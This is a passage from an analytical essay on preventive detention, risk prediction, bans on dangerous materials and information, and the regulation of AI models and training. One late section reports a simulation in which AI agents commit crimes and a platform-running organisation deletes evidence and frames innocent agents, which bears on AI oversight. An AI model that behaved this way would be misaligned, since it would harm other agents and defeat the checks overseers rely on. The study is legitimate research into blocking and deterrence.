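Bayes' rule gives the predictive value of any such test. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Flagged planners make up a share *b* × *s* of all users, and flagged innocent people make up a share (1 − *b*) × *f*. The predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

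predictive value = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the example, *bs* is about one in 10 million and (1 − *b*)*f* is about one in 10,000, a thousand times larger. Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, since the system would catch 100 planners instead of 99. For half the flags to be right, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 10 million.

In theory, a second test could clear most of the innocent users. If another detector of the same accuracy checked everyone the first had flagged, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 98 planners and ten innocent users would remain. But the two detectors would probably make related mistakes. Both could flag a novelist's notes for a story about a bombing, for example. An investigator who phones the novelist's publisher will do better, because she gets new information.

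The first flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a user is a planner from one in 10 million to about one in a thousand. That is a good reason to look more closely at someone, but not nearly enough to lock him up.

### A threshold for acting

The arithmetic on standards of proof, which weighed missed attacks against needless restrictions, can be extended to allow for restraint that fails. Let *p* be the probability that someone will attack, *e* the chance that restraining him would prevent it, *L* the loss from the attack and *c* the cost of restraining an innocent person. Restraint does more good than harm when

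*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*

so *p* must be above *c*/(*eL*).

Suppose that restraint always works, so *e* is 1, and that detaining an innocent person is as bad as losing 0.05 lives, or about two and a half years for someone with 50 years left. If an attack would kill ten people, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 10, or 0.5%. A flagged user has only a 0.1% chance of being a planner, so under the formula he may not be detained. Detaining everyone the detector flagged would save about 990 lives, but the harm to innocent people would be as bad as losing about 5,000 lives.

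If the attack would kill 10 million people, as an engineered disease might, the threshold falls to five in a billion. The base rate is 100 in a billion, so the formula would permit the state to detain every user of the service before anyone had read a message. Running the detector first would spare most of them, because only about one in a billion of the users it clears is a planner. But if an attack could kill more than 50 million people, the formula would permit detaining even the users the detector had cleared.

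### Replies to the arithmetic

Many people would say that the state may not do this, whatever the result of the calculation. On this view, a right limits what the state may do to someone and should not be counted in *c* as another cost. European law partly supports this view, since *Guzzardi* rules out detaining a whole category of people to prevent crime. Ferzan's requirement that a person has acted on a guilty intention would also protect almost every user.

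An absolute rule is hard to defend in extreme cases. If police knew that one of two men was about to release a deadly virus, and had no time to find out which, few people would want them to let both go. A more workable rule would set a minimum for *p* that does not fall as *L* rises. Legal standards of proof are supposed to work roughly this way. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities requires it whether someone might kill one person or a thousand.

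One can also accept the formula but question the numbers. Nobody can measure a risk of five in a billion, or tell it from one ten times smaller. The figure for *L* is just as doubtful, because most people who want to cause a plague couldn't. If only one planner in a million could kill 10 million people, and the rest would kill nobody, the average loss is ten lives and the threshold is 0.5% again. Estimates can also be too low, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that the state should hold back. But whoever estimates *L* has a lot of power over the result.

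The formula also compares detention only with doing nothing, although the state usually has less drastic options. Suppose that controls on dangerous materials would stop 99 attacks in 100. Detention could then prevent only the remaining one, so *e* is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 500 in a billion. That is above the base rate, so the formula no longer permits detaining everyone. The 100,000 flagged users would still be far above the threshold. For them, the less drastic option is a quick investigation that clears nearly all of them, and the case for detention has to rest on what the investigators find.

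### Testing predictions about people in detention

Officials who detain people rarely know how accurate their predictions are, although the discussion so far assumes that they do. If a prisoner would have been harmless, nobody finds out once he is detained, and if he behaves well inside, officials can say that detention prevented him from doing harm. Studying released prisoners doesn't solve the problem, since parole boards release the ones they think are safest. A proper test would require the state to release people it considers dangerous and count how many commit violence.

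Johnnie Baxstrom finished a sentence for assault in 1961, but New York kept him in a secure mental hospital run by its prison service because psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for an ordinary one. In *Baxstrom v Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that this denied him equal protection of the law, partly because he had not had the jury trial that state law offered to other patients. The ruling forced New York to move 967 patients in his position to ordinary mental hospitals.

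Steadman, in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, traced what happened to the Baxstrom patients over the next four years. The staff of the ordinary hospitals had feared these patients, but the state sent only 26 of them back to secure hospitals. About half left hospital altogether at some point. In the sample Steadman studied closely, 20% had some record of assault, in hospital or outside. Of 121 sampled patients who were released, 21 were arrested and nine were convicted of any offence, over an average of about two and a half years. Baxstrom won his release from a jury in May 1966 and died the next month during epileptic seizures.

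The psychiatrists had greatly overestimated the danger, but Steadman warned that these patients were not typical of the younger ones then entering secure hospitals. Their average age was 47, and they had already spent an average of 14 years in such hospitals, so some may have been dangerous when they arrived. He also compared them with 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Only 6% of the approved patients had a record of assault. The psychiatrists may therefore have been right about which group was riskier, although the approved patients were also about ten years older.

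Better predictors would have reduced the mistakes but not eliminated them. In one group of 98 released patients, 14 later behaved violently. Of the 98, 36 were under 50 and had more serious criminal records, and these 36 included 11 of the 14 violent patients. Keeping all 36 in hospital would have prevented most of the violence, but it would also have confined 25 people who did nothing violent.

Courts did little to correct the psychiatrists. In separate research on whether defendants were fit to stand trial, Steadman found that judges agreed with psychiatrists' recommendations about 90% of the time.

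### How accurate modern risk tools are

Since the late 1980s, psychiatrists and prison staff have increasingly used structured tools to assess risk. Some tools add up points for facts such as age and past convictions, while others give professionals a list of factors to consider. In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) combined studies of nine common tools, covering nearly 25,000 people in 13 countries.

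Tools for predicting violence put 92% of the people who later became violent in the moderate-risk or high-risk group, along with 64% of those who did not. In the typical study, 41% of the people in those groups went on to be violent, so if a state detained them all, most of the people it held would not have become violent. The tools were much better at identifying people who were safe to release, since 91% of those rated low-risk did not become violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

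Even the 41% figure depends on a high base rate. In the typical study of these tools, about 32% of the people became violent. If the same tool were used on a population in which only 1% would become violent, its predictive value would be about 1.4%, by Bayes' rule. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, a 2025 plan for a review of AI tools in psychiatry, notes that researchers have tested risk tools mainly on offenders and on psychiatric patients in the criminal justice system. Those results are weak evidence of how the tools would perform on the general public.

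More recent evidence is no more encouraging. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies that tested 36 tools on patients who had left secure hospitals. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later became violent than to one who did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the four tools with enough good data were right between 64% and 72% of the time.

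That measure shows only how well a tool ranks people. Anyone applying a threshold for detention also needs to know whether 30 in 100 people given a 30% risk will become violent. Only one of the 50 studies checked this. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and nearly all relied on official crime records, which miss unreported violence.

### The Southport warnings

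Officials can also fail to act against someone who is dangerous. The Southport attacker's schools referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. The first referral, in December 2019, when he was 13, concerned a knife and his searches for school shootings. The other two concerned his online interest in Libya, its former ruler Gaddafi, the London bombings, the IRA and the Israel-Palestine conflict. Each time, police closed the case without sending it to Channel, a scheme in which a panel from several agencies can offer mentoring and other help.

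A public inquiry reported on these failures in April 2026. Mahmood told MPs it had found that police should have sent him to Channel but thought him unsuitable because he had no fixed ideology, which went against the guidance at the time. They had also considered each referral separately.

A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose one teenager in 100,000 will commit such an attack, and each of three warning signs is ten times as common among future attackers as among other teenagers. An official who looks at only one sign would put the risk for a teenager who shows it at about one in 10,000. If the signs are independent, a teenager who shows all three has a risk of about one in 100. That is ample reason to offer a 14-year-old a mentor, though it would not justify locking him up.

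The clearest missed chance to stop Axel Rudakubana came in March 2022, when police found him on a bus with a knife. The inquiry concluded that if officers had considered this alongside his history, they would have arrested him and discovered his terrorist manual and the seeds he had bought to make ricin, according to V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*. Carrying a knife in public without a good reason is already a crime, so the arrest would not have depended on a forecast. Officers could have used his history to judge how seriously to treat an offence he had already committed.

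Anyone reading his file now knows what he went on to do, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, counted 6,921 referrals in 2023–24, of which Channel took on 512. Only a tiny proportion of people referred will ever turn to terrorism, he wrote, and "only hindsight can reveal their identities". To test the warning signs, researchers would need to know how many other boys had similar records and hurt nobody.

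Hall doubts that anyone could have identified the attacker from his browsing history alone. He says there is "no supercomputer or algorithm" that can scan everyone's communications and separate attackers from fantasists. He cites a survey in which 9% of people using social video platforms had come across radicalising or terrorist content within three months. Better software may read messages more accurately than police officers do, but a boy who will attack may write much the same things as a boy who only imagines it, and then no software could tell them apart by their messages.

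The Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026), a note of an expert meeting, reaches a similar view of people fixated on violence but without a clear ideology. Their risk factors include childhood trauma, grievances and mental illness, but the combination differs from case to case. The experts also found limited evidence that any intervention works on them. Both *p* and *e* in the threshold formula are therefore largely unknown for this group.

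Ministers have nevertheless accepted all the recommendations from the inquiry's first phase, according to The Spectator's *Will anything change after the Southport attack?* (2026). The second phase, due to report in spring 2027, will consider a risk-assessment tool that all public services could share. Local Government Lawyer reports that it will also consider whether to restrict or monitor internet access for children whose risk to others passes a significant threshold. An education official told the inquiry in October that Prevent was "not working" for schools (Lucas, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*, 2026).

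A wider system would catch more boys like the Southport attacker but also flag many more who are harmless. At least 65% of Prevent referrals of children from schools and colleges are already sent back to the school or college, according to the Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026). Those children were not necessarily harmless, since police also closed the Southport attacker's case.

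In the same data, autism made up 16% of the health conditions recorded in referrals, while about 3% of schoolchildren are autistic, the Children's Commissioner for England reports. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of conditions, not of children, and 60% of referrals had no information about health conditions. But a tool trained on these referrals could treat autism as a sign of danger. In the Southport case, by contrast, the boy's diagnosis led professionals to pay too much attention to his vulnerability and too little to the threat he posed.

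### Harcourt's case against prediction

Bernard Harcourt, an American legal scholar, argues in *Against Prediction* (2007) that forecasting crime can do harm even when the forecasts are accurate. He criticises "actuarial" justice, in which officials treat a person according to the record of a group he belongs to, as insurers do when they charge young drivers more.

Suppose a city has 200,000 young men, 10% of whom carry illegal knives, and 800,000 other adults, 5% of whom do. Young men make up a third of the carriers. If police direct 60% of their searches at young men, young men will make up three-quarters of the arrests. Software that learns from those arrests will rate young men as riskier than they are, and police may then search them even more, a cycle Harcourt calls a ratchet.

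Targeting can also increase crime. Suppose the extra searches reduce knife-carrying among young men from 10% to 9%, but other adults notice that police rarely search them, and their rate rises from 5% to 6%. The city then has 2,000 fewer carriers among young men and 8,000 more among other adults. This happens only if the group police neglect responds more strongly to the change in searches than the group they target.

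Harcourt also worries that prediction changes what people think is just. Once officials can estimate who will reoffend, basing a sentence on that estimate begins to seem natural, although nobody has shown that an offender deserves more punishment because people like him often reoffend. Robinson made a similar complaint about sentences that include hidden preventive detention.

The argument about deterrence matters less for terrorists who expect to die, and the ratchet is more relevant. Anderson points out that people who have left school may have little contact with the public bodies with a duty under Prevent, so a tool trained on referrals would have a lot of data on pupils and little on unemployed men of 30. Harcourt would rather choose people for searches at random. Random searches can find knives, but if one person in 10 million is planning an attack, they would almost never find him.

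### What the European Union has banned

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling him or assessing his personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from his personal data. Examples of these characteristics in the Act's preamble include nationality, place of birth, debts and type of car. Police therefore may not use software that rates a man as a likely burglar only because he is poor and lives in a certain district.

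The ban does not cover AI that helps a person assess whether someone is involved in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Detectives who find a man with a knife and a list of targets can use AI to search his phone. Police may also use systems that combine profiling with other evidence, though the Act classes these as high-risk and imposes duties such as human oversight.

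Other kinds of prediction fall outside the ban. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, notes that campaigners wanted the Act to cover software that predicts where crime will happen, but the final text left this out. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security. Because it regulates only AI, it does not stop a psychologist from scoring a prisoner on a paper checklist, even if the questions cover the same characteristics.

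The word "solely" may be a weak limit. A police force could add one minor fact to a profile, or have an officer approve each score without really checking it, and then argue that the decision did not rest on profiling alone. Courts will have to decide how much the other evidence must contribute.

The ban depends on the kind of evidence used, not on the system's accuracy. It would forbid a prediction based on personality alone, even a highly accurate one. But police could probably use the online service's detector to support their own assessment if it flagged only users who had sent messages directly linked to a crime, even if 999 in every 1,000 flags were wrong.

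## Prohibiting dangerous materials, tools and information

The state can control the means of doing harm instead of using risk scores, profiles and message scanners to look for dangerous people. It can ban a poison, or let only licensed people keep it, without working out which of its owners might kill someone.

The angry man from earlier bought chemicals that could make a bomb but hasn't decided whether to use them, so he has not committed an attempt or an offence of preparation. But under Britain's Poisons Act 1972, members of the public need a licence to possess certain chemicals that bombers use. If his chemicals are among them and he has no licence, he is already guilty of an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The police can take the chemicals, and prosecutors don't have to prove anything about his plans.

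When officials ban a chemical, they predict how much harm would follow if anyone could buy it, not whether a particular person is dangerous. The ban treats a harmless owner the same as a bomber, so it does not accuse the owner of being dangerous. An owner who obeys it loses access to one product but keeps his liberty.

Licensing takes up lawful users' time. Suppose a million people a year want a chemical for cleaning or gardening, and each spends two hours getting a licence. Together they lose about 230 years, or nearly five lives of 50 years. Counting an hour of paperwork as an hour of life lost overstates the burden, but by that measure the licence must save about five lives a year to be worthwhile. If only a thousand laboratories need the material, the licence has to save only one life every 200 years or so. Licences therefore suit things that can kill many people and that few people need.

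Licensing also brings back some judgement of individuals, because someone has to decide who gets a licence. British applicants must disclose criminal convictions and relevant health problems. A patient attacker can still look respectable. Before he bombed Oslo in 2011, Anders Breivik registered a farming business so that he could buy fertiliser without arousing suspicion.

### Biological materials

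The US biological weapons statute, section 175 of the federal criminal code, contains two offences. The first is knowingly developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon". Prosecutors must prove that purpose, and the maximum sentence is life in prison.

Congress added the second offence in October 2001. It covers anyone who knowingly possesses an agent whose type or quantity is not, in the circumstances, reasonably justified by protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose. The maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner planned to hurt anyone. The offence resembles the British one of possessing an article for a terrorist purpose, except that an American jury considers whether the owner lacked a peaceful purpose rather than whether he had a violent one.

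A separate section makes it a crime to possess the most dangerous agents without registering. It also bars some people from possessing them at all, including anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison and anyone whom a court has ever committed to a mental institution. This is the kind of judgement by group that Harcourt criticises, but losing access to anthrax is a much smaller burden than detention.

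A test of "reasonable justification" can put unusual but harmless people at risk. In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called the emergency services because his wife had died in the night. Police noticed laboratory equipment and bacteria he used in his exhibitions, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria were harmless. A grand jury charged him only with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge dismissed the case four years later.

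Prosecutors have also stretched a similar law on chemical weapons. They used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover and given her a minor burn. In *Bond v United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a case.

### AI models made for abuse

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans SIM farms, which hold many phone SIM cards and can send scam texts in bulk, and electronic devices for stealing vehicles. It also creates an offence covering AI models that generate images of child sexual abuse.

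It was already a crime to make or possess images of child sexual abuse, but not to make or possess an AI model built to produce them. The UK government's factsheet on the Act explains that offenders take an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It also found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

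The UK Parliament made it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating such images or making their creation easier, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which should cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence, a director who agreed to it or deliberately ignored it is guilty too.

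The defendant has to prove any defence he relies on. The main ones are:

- someone sent him the generator unasked, and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time (possession only)
- he did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was (possession and supply)
- he was preventing or investigating crime, or working for the intelligence agencies or Ofcom, the communications regulator.

Internet companies are also exempt if they only carry or briefly store users' data, or host a generator unknowingly and remove it promptly once they know.

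There is no general defence for researchers. By contrast, the UK Parliament allowed a defence of "legitimate reason" for a new Scottish offence of possessing advice on creating child sexual abuse images. The lack of a defence matters because the older offences had already stopped developers from testing whether their own models could produce abuse images, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise organisations to run such tests, but an independent researcher without permission still risks prosecution. In late August 2026 the official text marked the image-generator offence as not yet in force.

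### Could "made or adapted for" define a dangerous general-purpose model?

The phrase fits a model trained on abuse images, and would equally fit one retrained to help design weapons. But a company that sells a general-purpose model makes it for writing letters, checking code and thousands of other tasks. The company did not make it to help terrorists, even if it could help one.

Ministers rely on this limit when they promise in the factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act contains no exemption for developers, so their protection depends on having made their models for another purpose.

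The UK Parliament took a different approach to the related offence of making, adapting or supplying "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate pictures of real people. A tool counts if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied it for that use. The defendant has a defence if he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who had not consented. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October.

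| Offence | What makes the thing unlawful | Is possession enough? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon (US) | It is for use as a weapon | Yes | Life |
| Unjustified biological agent (US) | Its type or quantity has no reasonable peaceful justification | Yes | 10 years |
| AI abuse-image generator (UK) | Someone made or adapted it for that use | Yes | 5 years |
| Nudification tool (UK) | A reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied it for that use | No | 3 years |

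None of these tests fits a general-purpose model easily. The first, third and fourth depend on a purpose that its developer does not have. The second depends on whether the owner can justify having the model, and almost every owner could.

American copyright law has faced the same difficulty. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for piracy by users of its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that companies could be liable for file-sharing software that they had promoted as a way to infringe copyright. Together these rulings protect companies that sell general-purpose products without promoting infringement. This approach suits copyright because no single pirated film does much damage, but an AI model that helped one user start a pandemic would do enormous harm even if all its other uses were harmless.

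A law against such models would therefore have to define them by what they can do. It could borrow the defence from the nudification offence and make it a crime to supply a model with a specified dangerous ability unless the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. A company that runs the model on its own computers could meet that test by blocking dangerous requests and watching for attempts to evade the block. A company that publishes the weights would find the test much harder to meet, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. For the most capable models, the offence might amount to a ban on publication.

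A 2026 Queensland bill would prohibit people from possessing or distributing blueprints for 3D-printed firearms. Russell Field, a government member of the state parliament, defended the ban in a speech, arguing that people can make such guns at home without the authorities knowing. New South Wales has had a similar offence since 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A gun blueprint has one obvious use, so lawmakers can define what is banned by its content, without considering its author's intent. But a blueprint is also information, and banning information raises objections that banning a poison does not.

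### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from public sources and interviews, and wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The US government asked a federal court to block publication.

American courts almost never forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren distinguished that case because the Pentagon Papers were about past events and no statute had authorised an injunction. The Atomic Energy Act did authorise one, and it treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person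 was a journalist with no access to secrets.

Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would infringe a cherished right, while wrongly letting it publish could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He granted the injunction in March. As in the threshold formula, the size of the possible disaster justified restraint despite its low probability.

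The case collapsed within six months. Researchers found reports with similar information on the open shelves of a government library, where officials had put them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out his own account in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed it on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. The magazine then published the article, and no appeal court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

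Warren may have been right about the danger, but his order could bind only the parties to the case, and if one journalist can assemble a secret from public sources, other people can too.

### Incitement and instruction

Most American law on dangerous speech is about persuasion. In *Brandenburg v Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally of possible "revengeance". It held that a state may punish a speaker for advocating violence only if he intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

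This test fits technical instructions badly. A manual need not urge anyone to do anything, and its reader may use it years later. In *Rice v Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a handbook for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The court treated the book as help with a crime. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book, so the ruling does not settle whether a publisher that intends no harm can be held liable.

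Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, which Congress passed in 1999, makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it. The law applies only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular person being taught intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A chemistry lecturer who explains explosions to a class does not break this law, but she would if a student told her that he wanted to blow up a courthouse and she kept helping him.

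An intent requirement protects honest teachers, but it also means that section 842(p) would rarely apply to a company that publishes model weights or a scientist who publishes a method. A legislature that wanted to stop them would need a ban that applies regardless of the publisher's intent.

### Computer code as speech

In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon, and people needed a licence to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeal court ruled for him in *Bernstein v Department of Justice*, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so the licence requirement restrained speech and lacked the safeguards that such a restraint needs. The court later withdrew the ruling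 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v Daley* (2000), a US appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may have more room to regulate code because it also makes computers do things. The following year, in *Universal City Studios v Corley*, another appeal court upheld an order against a website that offered a program for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech, but ruled that the order was aimed at what the program did.

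### Publishing model weights

The case for banning publication of a dangerous AI model's weights starts from *Corley*. People download the weights to run the model, not to learn ideas from billions of numbers, so a ban would regulate what the weights do more than what they express. Publication also cannot be reversed. In May 2013, people downloaded the plans for a 3D-printed pistol about 100,000 times in a few days before the US State Department demanded their removal. When the publisher later sued, an appeals court declined to suspend the restriction while the case continued, partly because the harm from publication would be permanent.

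Opponents can reply that researchers do learn from weights, because they can examine a published model for hidden flaws in ways that its developer may not allow on its own computers. A small company or a hospital can also run a published model without sending private data to anyone. Requiring a licence before publication is also the kind of restraint that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. The strongest reply comes from *Progressive*. If developers abroad publish an equally capable model, the ban burdens everyone at home without keeping that capability from terrorists.

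The argument from function is legally stronger. An American court would probably uphold a narrow ban on models that had shown a specific, very dangerous ability in tests, and strike down a ban on all large models. The reply from *Progressive* is mainly about whether such a ban would work. That reply is weaker the longer the publisher's lead would last, because even a delay is useful if governments use it to prepare defences. The legal obstacles are lower elsewhere. The European Convention protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it for public safety if the restriction is proportionate.

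### Publishing research methods

A ban on publishing research methods is much harder to defend. People read, discuss and correct the ideas in a scientific paper, and other scientists often need the method to find the paper's mistakes or develop a defence against the method. A ban on papers about a given subject would also be based directly on their content, which American courts very rarely allow. Officials would have to judge what is dangerous before most experts had seen it.

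The best argument for banning the publication of a dangerous method is that it can do more harm than publishing an AI model. A published model has fixed abilities, but a cheap new way to train models, or to alter a virus, could help anyone who reads about it for decades to come. The Atomic Energy Act shows that a democracy can tolerate secrecy in one narrow field of science. But nuclear secrets were easier to keep, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a state's resources even with the design in hand.

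Governments have tried a milder approach in biology. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. It changed its mind three months later, and both papers appeared in full, including their methods. One of the studies, by Ron Fouchier, alarmed many biologists, and the Dutch government had meanwhile required him to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad. He obtained it under protest. In 2013 a Dutch court agreed that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 because he already had it and so had nothing left to dispute.

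### Making crime impossible

All these bans rely on people to obey them, but a government can instead try to make disobeying impossible. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), Michael Rich, an American law professor, discussed sensors that stop a car from moving if the driver has drunk too much. Many companies that make synthetic DNA already check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and an AI company can program its model to refuse certain requests.

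Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, uses the term "technological management" for controlling people's behaviour by making wrongdoing physically impossible. A criminal law gives people a reason to behave well, while a physical block works whether or not they understand the reason for it. He worries that people who could never do wrong might forget why it was wrong, and could not show that they obeyed out of conscience. A block also leaves no room for justified disobedience. The writer Evgeny Morozov gives the example of Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955. A fully automated bus might never have let her sit there.

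Brownsword accepts some technical prevention but would avoid it where people reasonably disagree about the rule. Elsewhere, he wants people to remember the reason for the rule. On that view, a block on ordering dangerous viruses is easy to accept, since hardly anyone has a conscientious reason to make one at home, but a block on attending unlawful protests would be far worse.

### Blocking and deterrence among simulated agents

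*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, November 2026) reports an experiment that compared blocking with punishment in a simulated town of ten AI agents, all running on one of xAI's Grok models. In each simulated hour, every agent could use some of 39 tools to talk, work, vote or move around. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

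The second of their four studies compared four sets of rules, with five runs of three simulated days each. Under the first, nothing happened to offenders. Under the second, agents could report a crime, and reports succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes (30% of the time for a punch, for example). Under the third, the system kept a signed record of every action, so any true report succeeded. Under the fourth, the system refused all four crime tools.

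| Rules | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Blocking | 0 (37 refused) | 0 |

Nine of the ten agents committed fewer crimes under punishment, and fewest when proof was certain. Punishment appears useless in the first column because the tenth agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Anchor had been instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation.

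Few agents reported crimes in that study, because they had to walk to a police station first. In the third study they could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. Making proof certain raised the share of reports that succeeded from 42% to 92%, and there were fewer crimes in total (118 compared with 154). But Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments and kept committing crimes. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

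The penalties were also too weak to deter a calculating offender, who gained 80 points of influence from an intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported and proof certain, the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the gain. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

Blocking was bound to succeed, since an agent cannot commit a crime with a tool that the system refuses to run. The experiment is more informative about how these agents responded to punishment, but that evidence is thin. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used one model, a few short runs and a single determined offender. They also told the agents how likely proof was, so they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. They did not measure what honest agents lost through blocking, or let any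 agent attack the blocking system. They designed that system themselves, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data. They warn against applying findings about deterring people to AI agents, and applying findings about AI agents to people is at least as risky.

The results also show how a partial block can fail. In one run of the first study, the system allowed a limited number of each crime, and agents who had reached their limit for intimidation began punching. Blocking also did not stop agents from doing harm with permitted tools, for example by lying to one another.

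In the last study, the researchers tested what happens if whoever runs the block is dishonest. They divided the agents among three organisations and programmed the one running the platform to cheat. It let through 71 crimes by its own agents, deleted the evidence and had innocent agents punished on 55 false reports. When the other organisations checked every action for themselves, the same cheating achieved nothing. The researchers expected this result, but the weakness exists outside the simulation too.

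A man under a TPIM can ask the High Court to review it, but a scientist may never learn which rule led a company's software to reject her DNA order, or whether the company applies that rule to its own staff. Lawmakers who require such blocks could also require companies to give reasons, keep a record of refusals for an outside body to inspect, and offer a quick appeal to a person who can lift the block.

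## Halting dangerous AI development: licences, training stops and chip controls

A ban on publishing model weights does not address the risks from a model that its developer keeps private. Thieves could still copy the weights, and the company could use the model internally without testing it. To address those risks, a government would have to act earlier, by stopping the company from training the model or from getting the chips it needs.

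Lawmakers usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. A company with 100,000 of them would need about a month to reach 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the threshold in California's law. Officials would have a few weeks to stop such a run, but no American statute expressly gives them the power to do so.

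### What binds developers in December 2026

| Instrument | Status | Trigger | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | A model on the EU market that took more than 10^25 operations to train | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
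| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US chip export controls | In force | Export of listed chips | Commerce Department | Fines, or up to 20 years in prison |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signing it | The companies | None |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | An "unacceptable risk" to the public | Government | A block on training or release |
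| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal | 10^24 operations | Member states and an international body | A ban on the run; force against outsiders as a last resort |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to granting a power to halt AI development. It presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can demand changes, and it can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would struggle to justify stopping a training run and would have to rely mainly on the threat of cutting the developer off from European customers.

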